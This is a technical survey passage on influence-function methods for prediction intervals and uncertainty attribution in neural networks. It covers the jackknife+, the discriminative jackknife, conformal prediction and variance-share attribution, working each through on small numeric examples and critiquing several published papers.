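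The second property is discrimination, which means that intervals are wider where the model's errors are larger. If $W(x)$ is the width of the interval and $\ell(x)$ the model's loss at $x$, then for any two inputs

$$\mathbb{E}[W(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}[W(x')] \iff \mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\ell(x')].$$

An interval can have the first property without the second. Suppose a model predicts the average outcome for each of two equally large groups, and outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 10 in the second. Intervals of plus or minus 12.8 around the predictions contain nearly every outcome in the first group and 80% of those in the second. Overall coverage is 90%, as intended, but the intervals are far too wide for the first group and too narrow for the second.

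### The jackknife and the jackknife+

The obvious way to build an interval is to look at the model's errors on its own training data. These errors are usually too small, because the model has adapted to those very examples. The jackknife uses leave-one-out errors instead. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the prediction, $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and

$$r_i = \left|y_i - f(x_i;\theta_{-i})\right|$$

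for the resulting error, or residual. The interval is $f(x;\theta^*) \pm q$, where $q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ residuals. Since $q$ does not depend on $x$, every interval has the same width, and discrimination is impossible.

The jackknife can also fall far short of its target coverage. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) construct a case with zero coverage, where the learning algorithm always does worse with $n$ examples than with $n-1$. The leave-one-out residuals therefore come from better models than the one in use. That case is artificial, but they also found extremely poor coverage in ordinary least squares when the number of examples was close to the number of inputs.

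Their remedy, the jackknife+, replaces the full model's prediction with the leave-one-out predictions:

$$C(x) = \left[\,q^-\{f(x;\theta_{-i}) - r_i\},\ \ q^+\{f(x;\theta_{-i}) + r_i\}\,\right].$$

Here $q^-$ takes the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of the $n$ values and $q^+$ the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest. The interval's width can now vary with the input, because the leave-one-out models' predictions may be close together at one input and far apart at another.

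Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for any model and any data distribution. They assume only that the training and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and that the order of the training data does not affect the fitted model.

The proof compares the $n+1$ examples (the training set and the test example) in pairs. For each pair, a model trained on the other $n-1$ examples predicts both, and the example with the larger error loses. An example is strange if it loses at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its comparisons. If the true value $y$ falls outside the interval, the test example is strange, because its error exceeds $r_i$ in that many comparisons.

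Now suppose that $s$ examples are strange. Each of them avoids losing at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$ times. But two examples cannot both lose the same comparison, so each of the $s(s-1)/2$ comparisons between strange examples has at least one that avoids losing. Therefore

$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2} \le s\left(\alpha(n+1)-1\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le 2\alpha(n+1)-1.$$

Less than a fraction $2\alpha$ of the examples are strange, and the test example is as likely to be strange as any other.

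This argument works because the same model makes predictions for both members of a pair and was fitted to neither. The ordinary jackknife lacks this symmetry because its full model was fitted to the training example but not to the test example. According to *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020), restoring the symmetry makes a theory without further assumptions possible.

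The guarantee needs the factor of 2, because Barber and colleagues construct cases in which coverage falls to nearly $1-2\alpha$ as $n$ grows. They also offer a more cautious version, the jackknife-minmax, which starts from the lowest and highest leave-one-out predictions. It guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

In practice, the coverage of both the jackknife and the jackknife+ tends to be close to $1-\alpha$ when the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one example barely changes its predictions. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) shows that the two methods become equivalent in large samples under such conditions.

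Although stability helps coverage, it makes discrimination harder. With 100 examples in each of the two groups above, removing an outcome that lies 20 from its group's average moves that average by only 0.2. The jackknife+ intervals are therefore almost the same width in both groups, despite a tenfold difference in noise.

### The algorithm on four numbers

The discriminative jackknife is the jackknife+ with estimated models in place of retrained ones. For each training example, it sums the first $m$ terms of the influence series to estimate $\theta_{-i}$, and uses this estimate to compute the residual $r_i$. For a test input $x$ it then computes the shift

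$$v_i(x) = f(x;\theta^*) - f(x;\theta_{-i}),$$

and takes the two quantiles of $f(x;\theta^*) - v_i(x) \pm r_i$ as the ends of the interval. The residuals are the same for every test input, so they need computing only once. The shifts take $n$ further runs of the network for each new input, and only they can make one interval wider than another.

For the data 0, 1, 2 and 9, the model predicts the mean, and exact retraining gives these values:

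| Value removed | Mean of the rest | Residual | Mean − residual | Mean + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1 | 6.33 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | −7 | 9 |

Let $\alpha = 0.25$, which sets a coverage target of 75%. With $n = 4$, the lower end of the interval is the smallest value in the fourth column and the upper end is the largest value in the fifth, which gives $[-7, 9]$. The ordinary jackknife gives $3 \pm 8$, or $[-5, 11]$. A 90% target would need at least nine examples, because with fewer the required rank would exceed the number of residuals.

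Influence estimates lead to a narrower interval:

| Estimate | Mean without the 9 | Residual of the 9 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 1.5 | 7.5 | [−6, 9] |
| Second order | 1.125 | 7.875 | [−6.75, 9] |
| Retraining | 1 | 8 | [−7, 9] |

The upper end stays at 9 because, when a leave-one-out mean lies below the removed value, adding the residual to that mean gives back the removed value.

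The interval is too narrow because the estimates understate the residuals. As in the previous section, removing an example with leverage $h$ from a least-squares fit divides its residual $e$ by $1-h$, which gives an infinite series:

$$\frac{e}{1-h} = e\left(1 + h + h^2 + \dots\right).$$

The first-order estimate stops at $e(1+h)$ and the second-order estimate at $e(1+h+h^2)$. Since the leverage $h$ is below 1, the first is always less than twice the training residual $e$ in magnitude, and the second less than three times. With a leverage of 0.9, the true factor is 10, but the estimates give 1.9 and 2.71.

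This could be a serious problem for a network flexible enough to fit its training data almost perfectly. If the network behaves like its linear approximation, the estimated residuals will also be almost zero, even if its errors on new data are large.

### What the theorem guarantees

Alaa and van der Schaar state that their intervals have coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for any model as $m$, the number of terms in the series, goes to infinity. The proof applies the theorem of Barber and colleagues to the leave-one-out models that the full series recovers. For a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is therefore 80%, and the guarantee holds only if the series reproduces the retrained models.

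The appendix requires that influence functions of every order exist, but the Taylor series they form can still diverge or converge to the wrong value, for instance when the retrained network ends up in a different minimum.

Alaa and van der Schaar found second-order terms sufficient in practice, but the theorem does not cover a series truncated at second order. Their overview of uncertainty methods still lists $1-2\alpha$ as the coverage of the discriminative jackknife, without stating the theorem's condition.

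The proof fails for a truncated series because an estimated leave-one-out model still depends partly on the removed example. If the 9 in the four-number data is changed to 13, the mean of the other three numbers is still 1, but the first-order estimate of it rises from 1.5 to 1.75. The comparisons between pairs would then compare the model's error on a training example that partly influenced it with its error on a test example that did not.

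Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) state their coverage guarantee more carefully in *JAWS*. They build jackknife+ intervals from influence functions of orders 1 to 3, and prove coverage only in the limit of infinitely many training examples or infinitely many terms. The theorem also requires the loss to have bounded derivatives and to curve upwards strongly enough near the fitted parameters. They state that the version without retraining has no finite-sample guarantee.

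### Errors in the published formulas

The 2020 paper gives inconsistent formulas for its method, so anyone implementing it will have to choose between them. With the sign error noted in the previous section, the second-order interval on the worked data is $[-5.25, 9]$. This is narrower than the first-order interval, although the extra term should have made it wider.

The third-derivative term missing from the main text matters here too. Alaa and van der Schaar trained their networks on squared error. The third derivative of this loss with respect to the parameters is generally not zero for a network, as it would be for a linear model, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. The omission would therefore be harmless for a linear model but not generally for their networks.

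Two more slips affect the numbers. The main text defines the Hessian as a sum over examples, but the loss is an average, so the first-order effect comes out $n$ times too small. In the worked example, the estimated mean without the 9 would be 2.625 instead of 1.5. The definition of the lower quantile also negates the values without changing the sign back, so even with exact retraining the lower end of the example's interval would be −1 instead of −7. These may all be misprints, and the paper alone doesn't show whether the experiment code contains them.

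One plot in the paper could also mislead readers about first-order influence. It shows intervals for a network trained on inputs clustered around zero. The intervals widen away from the cluster with second-order terms but have the same width everywhere with first-order terms. Alaa and van der Schaar present this as evidence that second-order terms capture uncertainty from scarce data.

First-order intervals can vary in width with $x$. The earlier example fitted a line through the origin to (1, 2), (5, 4) and (10, 23). The first-order estimates of its slope after removing each point are 2, 2.24 and 1.76, and the lines with these slopes spread apart as $x$ grows. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the interval is 14.4 wide at $x = 1$, 17.3 at $x = 10$ and 22.1 at $x = 20$. The width in the plot is probably constant because the estimated shifts were tiny compared with the residuals. Using the summed Hessian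 as printed would shrink the shifts in this way.

### Tests on small networks

Alaa and van der Schaar first tested their method on artificial data from $y = x^3$ plus noise. The intervals widened with more noise and narrowed with more training data, down to a minimum width set by the noise. Coverage reached its target at every noise level.

The next experiment used four standard regression data sets, with 80% of each for training and 20% for testing. The model was a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, and the coverage target was 90%. Discrimination was scored by how well the width of each interval predicted whether the model's error would be among the largest tenth, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 if the largest errors have the widest intervals, and about 0.1 if the intervals are ranked at random.

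The experiments compare the discriminative jackknife with four other methods. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and measures how much the output varies. Probabilistic backpropagation and the Bayesian neural network both use a distribution over parameters instead of a single best setting, and a deep ensemble averages several networks. Each cell in the results table gives coverage, AUPRC and mean squared error.

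| Method | Yacht | Housing | Energy | Kin8nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 95.9%, 0.87, 26.55 | 99.8%, 0.80, 33.87 | 98.1%, 0.77, 11.06 | 93.8%, 0.88, 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100%, 0.67, 150.93 | 99.6%, 0.86, 113.04 | 100%, 0.84, 92.57 | 100%, 0.83, 0.05 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 70.4%, 0.66, 22.21 | 5.0%, 0.85, 221.11 | 10.1%, 0.84, 201.73 | 89.9%, 0.82, 0.62 |
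| Deep ensemble | 0.0%, 0.87, 327.74 | 19.4%, 0.62, 61.82 | 23.6%, 0.80, 21.53 | 21.8%, 0.82, 0.03 |
| Bayesian network | 82.3%, 0.81, 317.94 | 89.0%, 0.88, 118.89 | no better than chance | 100%, 0.89, 0.68 |

The discriminative jackknife and Monte Carlo dropout both exceeded the coverage target on all four data sets. But an infinitely wide interval would have 100% coverage, and Alaa and van der Schaar don't report the widths for these data. The 99.8% coverage on the housing data, against a 90% target, suggests that those intervals were much wider than necessary.

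The method tied for first in discrimination on one data set, came second on another, and had the lowest reported score on the energy data. AUPRC depends only on the order of the interval widths, so a method can score well even if its widest interval is barely wider than its narrowest. Such intervals would be of little use for deciding how far to trust a prediction.

The differences in squared error weaken the comparison further. On the yacht data, the deep ensemble's error was twelve times that of the network behind the discriminative jackknife. Alaa and van der Schaar say that they used the same network settings for every method, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The squared error of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average squared error of the members, so the ensemble's five networks must on average have been far worse than the single one. Each method was therefore tested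 on how well it identified the largest errors of a different model, and some of those models were very poor.

The formula for the ensemble's intervals was also wrong. For a 90% interval under a normal distribution, the margin is 1.645 times the standard deviation, but the appendix describes multiplying 1.645 by the variance. When the standard deviation is 0.1, this makes the interval ten times too narrow. Even with the right formula, ensemble intervals would tend to contain the outcome too rarely, because disagreement between networks doesn't include the noise in the outcomes.

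The tests used small networks because the method has $O(npm)$ complexity for $n$ examples, $p$ parameters and $m$ terms. With 50,000 examples and a million parameters, the estimated leave-one-out models alone would require storing 50 billion numbers.

### Time series and changing inputs

The jackknife+ assumes exchangeable data, which many practical problems don't have. For example, measurements from the same patient on successive days are related, so leaving out one day removes little information. In *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions* (2020), Alaa and van der Schaar adapt the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. They leave out whole blocks of related data and use first-order influence to estimate each retrained network.

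Their theorem again gives coverage of $1-2\alpha$, this time explicitly for exact retraining, and requires the block length to match the time it takes for the process to stop depending on its past. They acknowledge that coverage with influence estimates depends on how well the estimates approximate the retrained networks.

They tested the method on 5,833 records of intensive-care patients receiving antibiotics, each covering up to ten days. The network predicted the next day's white blood cell count, in billions of cells per litre, and the target coverage was 90%. They compared the method with two others, one that learned the endpoints of the interval directly and one that used dropout.

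| Method | Coverage | Average width | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise influence | 94.4% | 13.18 | 20.24 |
| Learned interval ends | 83.6% | 8.29 | 22.39 |
| Dropout | 49.2% | 3.99 | 20.32 |

Only the influence method reached the target. Alaa and van der Schaar say that it did so without trivially exaggerating the width, but its intervals were 59% wider than those of the nearest rival. Its average interval was more than twice as wide as the normal range for white blood cells, which is 4 to 10. When they used the ends of the intervals to predict abnormal counts, the three methods had similar precision despite the difference in coverage, at 66% to 67% for low counts and 42% to 50% for high ones.

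Prinster and colleagues deal with a different violation, in which the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. This is called covariate shift. They give each leave-one-out value a weight proportional to

$$w(x_i) = \frac{\text{density of } x_i \text{ among test inputs}}{\text{density of } x_i \text{ among training inputs}},$$

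so that training examples resembling the test inputs count for more in the quantiles. With exact retraining and known weights, this restores the $1-2\alpha$ guarantee.

They trained small networks on 200 examples from each of five data sets and deliberately chose unrepresentative test inputs. On three of the data sets, their weighted intervals were the only ones based on influence estimates that consistently reached or nearly reached the 90% target, at every order from 1 to 3. The jackknife+ used the same estimated models without weights and fell short, so the weights account for the improvement. Under extreme shift, a single test input can carry so much weight that the interval becomes too wide to be useful.

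### Adding the test example to the data

Another way to measure uncertainty is to add the test example to the training data and see how easily the model could fit different answers. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) does this for classifiers. If the model could learn the label "dog" for a photograph almost as easily as "cat", it should not be very confident in either.

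Retraining with every possible label would be slow, so they use influence. Let $z_y$ be the test input with label $y$, and let $p(y)$ be the model's original probability for that label. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\left(1 + \frac{a}{n}\,I(z_y, z_y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\left(1 + \frac{a}{n}\,I(z_{y'}, z_{y'})\right)},$$

where $a$ controls how much weight the test example gets. The formula increases the probability of a label according to its self-influence, which is largest for labels that the model considers unlikely and for inputs unlike the training data.

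With two classes, self-influence equals $(1-p(y))^2 c$, where $c$ measures how unusual the input is. Suppose the model gives one class a probability of 99%. The new probability is 98.9% if $ac/n = 0.1$, as it might be for a familiar input, and 90.2% if $ac/n = 10$.

This correction can fail when the network is overconfident, because the ordinary influence function assumes that the adjusted model's predictions stay close to the original ones. Ng and colleagues therefore compute influence with softened probabilities, which let the model move further towards unlikely labels, and call this the Boltzmann influence function.

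To check the approximation, they fine-tuned a network on 60 test images with every possible label. For images of the kind the network had trained on, their estimate of how easily it could fit different labels had a correlation of 0.928 with the fine-tuning results. But the fine-tuning included a penalty for moving away from the original network, so this is not evidence about retraining from scratch. The method was 7 to 15 times faster than an earlier one that adjusts the parameters explicitly.

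Ng and colleagues then tested calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, on corrupted photographs. At the three most severe of five corruption levels, their method's probabilities were better calibrated than those of every other method tested, including an ensemble of 30 networks. The ensemble did better at the second-lowest level, and all the methods were similar at the lowest. Their method outputs probabilities, with no coverage guarantee.

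The same calculation can find mislabelled training examples. Ng and colleagues combined the model's loss with the new uncertainty measure and tested the combined score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With 60% random label noise, it ranked a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one 97.8% of the time. Plain self-influence did so 43.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although it reached 95.4% on mistakes made by human annotators. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, neither score did better than chance at finding human mistakes.

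For regression, the corresponding method is full conformal prediction. It adds the test input with a candidate value $y$ to the training data, retrains, and compares the candidate's residual with all the others. The interval includes the candidate unless its residual is among the largest. The true value's residual is equally likely to have any rank, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, without the factor of 2.

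Adding a candidate $y$ to 0, 1, 2 and 9 changes the mean to $(12+y)/5$. The candidate's residual is then $|4y-12|/5$, and the residual of the 9 is $|33-y|/5$. They are equal at $y = -7$ and $y = 9$, and outside this range the candidate has the largest residual. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the interval therefore runs from −7 to 9. The jackknife+ gives the same interval but guarantees only 50% coverage, compared with 75% here.

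Exact full conformal prediction would retrain a network for every candidate value and every test input. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, replace the retraining with one step:

$$\theta^+(y) = \theta^* + \frac{y - f(x;\theta^*)}{1+h}\,G^{-1}\phi, \qquad h = \phi^\top G^{-1}\phi.$$

Here $\phi$ is the gradient of the network's output at $x$, and $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix summed over the training data, plus a term for the penalty on large parameters. Dividing by $1+h$ accounts for the curvature that the new example adds, which a first-order influence function ignores. The step is exact for a linear model with squared error, so it reproduces the interval from −7 to 9. Tailor and colleagues also treat the network as linear near its trained parameters. Each signed residual is then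 a straight line in $y$, so they can calculate where the lines cross without trying candidate values.

The main comparison was with split conformal prediction, which trains a model on part of the data and sets the interval width from its residuals on the rest. It also guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage and needs no retraining or influence functions, but it trains the model on fewer examples. The table gives average widths at a 90% target, with coverage in brackets.

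| Data set (examples) | Split conformal | Gauss–Newton influence | Influence with a data split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 2.55 (89.6%) | 1.59 (87.4%) | 1.99 (89.4%) |
| Housing (506) | 10.6 (89.6%) | 9.18 (90.6%) | 13.1 (90.1%) |
| Energy (768) | 1.94 (89.4%) | 1.46 (88.3%) | 1.75 (90.5%) |
| Protein (45,730) | 13.0 (89.8%) | 10.2 (87.5%) | 12.7 (89.8%) |
| Facebook (81,311) | 16.4 (90.0%) | 18.4 (90.5%) | 21.5 (90.1%) |

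The influence intervals were narrower on the small data sets, where holding back half the examples hurts most. Tailor and colleagues say that the intervals also met the coverage target on these data sets but sometimes missed it on larger ones. However, their coverage test allows for larger chance deviations from the target on small data sets. A coverage of 87.4% passed on the yacht data, while 87.5% failed on the protein data, so the better results on small data may partly reflect a more lenient test.

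These results also cast doubt on the 2020 comparison. At a 99% target, Tailor and colleagues' intervals for the yacht data were 6.9 wide on average and contained 99% of the true values, so most errors were well below 3.5. Root mean squared errors on the same data ranged from 4.7 to 18.1 among the networks that Alaa and van der Schaar compared. A small network can evidently fit these data much better, and intervals that work for a poorly fitted network may not work for one that fits well.

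Tailor and colleagues give no guarantee for the basic method, since it only approximates retraining. The version in the last column has a guarantee because it trains the network on one part of the data, then fits a linear approximation of the network, for which the formulas are exact, to the other part. Its intervals were wider than those of split conformal prediction on the housing and Facebook data. On a harder task, drawing boxes around the faces of cats and dogs, its regions at an 85% target had less than 40% of the volume of the split conformal ones, with similar coverage. Tailor and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer on this task, to save computation.

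## Which training examples make a prediction uncertain

The discriminative jackknife uses influence to estimate how wrong a prediction might be. The same influences can show which training examples the uncertainty comes from. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) calls this task uncertainty attribution and leaves it for future work. The most direct method ranks examples by squared influence to find the ones that make a prediction unstable. Another ranks them by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without them, which can produce exactly the opposite order.

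### A variance made of squared influences

A different training set from the same source would produce a slightly different model, and so a different prediction for the same input. The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of the prediction across such training sets, using only one trained model.

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the prediction for input $x$, and define

$$u_i(x) = \nabla f(x;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

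Removing $z_i$ changes the prediction by about $u_i(x)/n$. By the von Mises expansion, the prediction is roughly what a model trained on unlimited data would give, minus the average of the $u_i(x)$. If the examples are independent draws, the variance of this average has no cross terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x;\theta^*)] \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Var}[u_i(x)].$$

The gradients average zero at the minimum, so the variance of $u_i(x)$ is just its mean square. Putting in the squares from the actual training set gives the estimate

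$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(x)^2.$$

Each term is the squared change in the prediction when one example is left out, as estimated by influence. No term is negative and the terms add up to the estimated variance, so dividing each by the total gives that example's share.

For the data 0, 1, 2 and 9, the influences on the mean are 3, 2, 1 and −6. Their squares add up to 50, so the variance estimate is 50/16, or 3.125. The 9 accounts for 72% of it. The last column of the table shows the new estimate after removing a value and refitting.

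| Value | Squared influence | Share of variance | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18% | 4.22 |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 4.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 5.41 |
| 9 | 36 | 72% | 0.22 |

Removing the 9 reduces the estimate by 93%, while removing any other value increases it. An example's share of the estimate therefore doesn't predict how much more certain the model would be without that example. The share also describes only the estimated variance, since every draw from the same source contributes equally to the true variance. The 9 has the largest share because it happened to land far from the other values. If it is a genuine observation, deleting it would make the model look more certain than it should be.

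### Noise and scarce data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes. More examples of the same kind cannot reduce it, although more informative inputs might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data and shrinks as the data set grows.

In the four-number data, the average squared distance from the mean is 12.5, which estimates the aleatoric variance of a new value. The epistemic variance of the mean is 3.125. With 400 numbers spread out in the same way, the aleatoric estimate would still be 12.5, but the epistemic variance would fall to about 0.03.

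The sum of squared influences estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but it also depends on noise, because noisy examples provide less information about the right prediction than clean ones. A prediction can therefore have a high $V(x)$ because the relevant training examples are noisy or because there are too few of them. Correcting labels would help in the first case and collecting data in the second. The sum leaves out training randomness and bias. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can have little variance and still be wrong almost everywhere.

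Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, try to separate the two causes by comparing two variance estimates. Both treat the network as linear near its trained parameters and assume squared-error training. With $\phi(x)$ and $G$ again standing for the output gradient and the summed, penalised Gauss–Newton matrix, the sensitivity of the prediction at $x$ to the label of $z_i$ is

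$$a_i(x) = \phi(x_i)^\top G^{-1}\phi(x).$$

With $\varepsilon_i$ for the training residual and $h_i = a_i(x_i)$ for the leverage, the two estimates are

$$V_{\text{Ho}}(x) = \hat\sigma^2\sum_i a_i(x)^2, \qquad V_{\text{HeC3}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)^2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2.$$

Ho (homoscedastic) assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. It treats the training inputs as fixed and uses the mean squared residual $\hat\sigma^2$ for every example. HeC3 (heteroscedastic) allows the noise variance to differ between inputs and treats the inputs as random. It would be the infinitesimal jackknife if it did not divide by $1-h_i$.

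That division can change the shares considerably. For the line fitted earlier to (1, 2), (5, 4) and (10, 23), the infinitesimal jackknife assigns half the variance at $x = 1$ to each of the last two points. HC3 assigns 6% to (5, 4) and 94% to (10, 23), in proportion to the squared changes in the prediction when the line is refitted without each point.

For the earlier two groups of 100 examples, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, Ho gives both groups' predictions a variance of about 0.5. HeC3 gives about 0.01 for the first group and 1 for the second. If either group had only four examples, both of its estimates would be far higher. A high ratio of HeC3 to Ho therefore points to noise, and it has a simple form:

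$$\hat\sigma^2\,\frac{V_{\text{HeC3}}(x)}{V_{\text{Ho}}(x)} = \sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{a_i(x)^2}{\sum_j a_j(x)^2}.$$

This is an average of squared leave-one-out residuals, weighted towards the training examples that matter most for the prediction.

Nodet and George first tested the estimates on small networks fitted to the curve $\sin(x)/x$, and measured the true variance by retraining 100 networks. When the noise was concentrated near zero, Ho was too low there and too high elsewhere, while HeC3 closely matched the variance from retraining. When there were few examples near zero, HeC3 was again accurate, but Ho severely underestimated the total uncertainty in that region. Ho does not account for the randomness in which inputs were collected, so it is an imperfect measure of scarcity.

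They then used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They randomly merged the ten classes of each data set into two, removed one original class from the training data and assigned random labels to the images in another. The ratio ranked a test image from the randomly labelled class above other test images 97% of the time for digits and 99% for clothing, compared with 92% and 80% for HeC3 alone.

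Ho scored 84% and 67% on this noise, although Nodet and George describe it as blind to the noise, which would mean a score of 50%. Ho may have done better than that because random labels affect the trained network, and therefore the gradients that Ho uses. For the class missing from the training data, the two estimates did about equally well, at roughly 80% for digits and 70% for clothing.

In a further test, they continued training after either correcting the labels or restoring the missing class. The ratio predicted which wrong answers the corrected labels would fix, scoring 91% for digits and 94% for clothing. The benefits of restoring the missing class were harder to predict, with no score above 81% for digits or 70% for clothing.

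All these experiments compare test images. The formula for HeC3 also gives each training example a share of the variance, but Nodet and George do not test whether those shares identify the noisy labels. The shares could mislead when a prediction is uncertain because a whole class is missing, since they still add up to 100% over the examples that are present, none of which is the cause. Leverages computed with EK-FAC can also exceed 1, so Nodet and George cap them at 0.9999. At the cap, the correction multiplies an example's squared residual by 100 million, which could give a single example almost all of the variance.

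### Comparison with dropout and ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so their disagreement measures the effect of training randomness. The infinitesimal jackknife leaves out this effect, but the two methods can still rank predictions similarly. Nodet and George trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each uncertainty score ranked a misclassified test image as more uncertain than a correctly classified one.

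| Uncertainty score | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 88% | 80% |
| Ho, all layers | 85% | 75% |
| HeC3, all layers | 86% | 75% |
| Ho, last layer only | 67% | 68% |
| HeC3, last layer only | 82% | 71% |

The single-network estimates took minutes, while the transformer ensemble took hours. But a ranking depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size, and Jain and Bates found that influence-based estimates can be much too small.

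They measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. Given a collection of plausible models with predicted probabilities $p$, this is

$$\operatorname{Ent}(\mathbb{E}[p]) - \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Ent}(p)],$$

where $\operatorname{Ent}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two models give a label probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.33, so the epistemic part is 0.37. If both models had said 50%, the total would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero.

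Jain and Bates prove that for a correctly specified model and a large training set, this quantity is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{p_k},$$

summed over the classes. It is therefore a variance of the kind that the infinitesimal jackknife estimates, adjusted to count for more when the true outcome is nearly certain.

They use the bootstrap to obtain a collection of models, repeatedly giving the training examples random weights and retraining. Their influence experiment replaces the retraining with an estimate of its effect on the parameters. They trained one small convolutional network on 6,000 MNIST digits and computed the influence of every example on the parameters of the last two layers, with the earlier layers frozen. For each of 100 random sets of weights, they multiplied each example's influence by the change in its weight and added the results to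 the parameters.

If predictions were linear in the parameters, the variance across such models would equal $V(x)$, apart from sampling error. For example, the bootstrap variance of the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 9 is also 50/16. The experiment is therefore a good test of the infinitesimal jackknife on a neural network.

Jain and Bates compared their influence-based uncertainty estimates with estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, using 100 predictions from a version of the network with dropout layers. The two sets of estimates were correlated, but the influence estimates were about ten times smaller. They suggest that this is because influence starts from a single trained model and so misses the randomness of training.

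A separate experiment with actual retraining makes this plausible. Ten networks with different seeds were trained on each of ten reweighted versions of CIFAR-10, and the seeds contributed about five times as much epistemic uncertainty as the reweighting. The seeds' contribution had a correlation of 0.87 with the uncertainty from a deep ensemble trained on the original data. If the digits network behaved similarly, an estimate that includes only the effect of the data would capture about a sixth of the total.

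The frozen layers could also explain part of the gap, since they keep the network's internal features the same however the data change. Dropout is not a ground truth either, because the size of its estimates depends on the fraction of units it switches off (here, half). The suggested explanation remains untested, because no version of the experiment computes influence for all layers or compares it directly with the reweighted networks.

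Jain and Bates also found that the spread within an ensemble is often much larger than the variation in the ensemble's average prediction across new training sets. A network's prediction can therefore vary widely within an ensemble even when its training examples contribute little to that variation. In that case, variance shares would explain only the small part that comes from the data.

### Examples that resolve uncertainty

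Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, look for the examples that make a prediction more certain. They score a set of training examples $S$ by information loss, the rise in the entropy of the prediction when $S$ is removed. An ordinary trained network gives a single output with no entropy, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a normal distribution to every prediction. They build it from the network's gradients. If $v(x)$ is the variance with all the data and $v_{-S}(x)$ the variance without $S$, the score is

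$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v_{-S}(x)}{v(x)}.$$

For a single example, the earlier notation makes the difference from variance shares easy to see. With $\sigma^2$ for the assumed noise variance, also used as the penalty in $G$, the new variance is

$$v_{-i}(x) = v(x) + \sigma^2\,\frac{a_i(x)^2}{1-h_i}.$$

The corresponding term in HeC3 is $a_i(x)^2\varepsilon_i^2/(1-h_i)^2$. Both terms contain the sensitivity $a_i(x)$, but only the HeC3 term contains the residual $\varepsilon_i$. Information loss, like Ho, assumes equal noise everywhere, so an example's label doesn't directly affect its score.

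The values 0, 1, 2 and 9 therefore reduce uncertainty equally, even though the 9 accounts for 72% of the infinitesimal jackknife variance. With no penalty on the parameter, removing any one of them raises the variance of the mean from $\sigma^2/4$ to $\sigma^2/3$, which raises the entropy by 0.14.

The ranking reverses for other data. The best-fitting line through the origin for the points (1, 5), (1, −1) and (10, 20) has slope 2 and passes through the distant point, (10, 20).

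| Point | Residual | Share of variance | Entropy rise if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 3 | 50% | 0.005 |
| (1, −1) | −3 | 50% | 0.005 |
| (10, 20) | 0 | 0% | 1.97 |

The two noisy points account for all the estimated variance, but removing one of them hardly affects the entropy. The distant point contributes nothing to the variance because the line fits it perfectly. But the slope depends heavily on that point, and without it $v(x)$ would be 51 times as large. In a real data set, ranking by variance share would tend to pick out suspect labels among many similar examples, whereas ranking by information loss would put correctly labelled examples with few substitutes higher.

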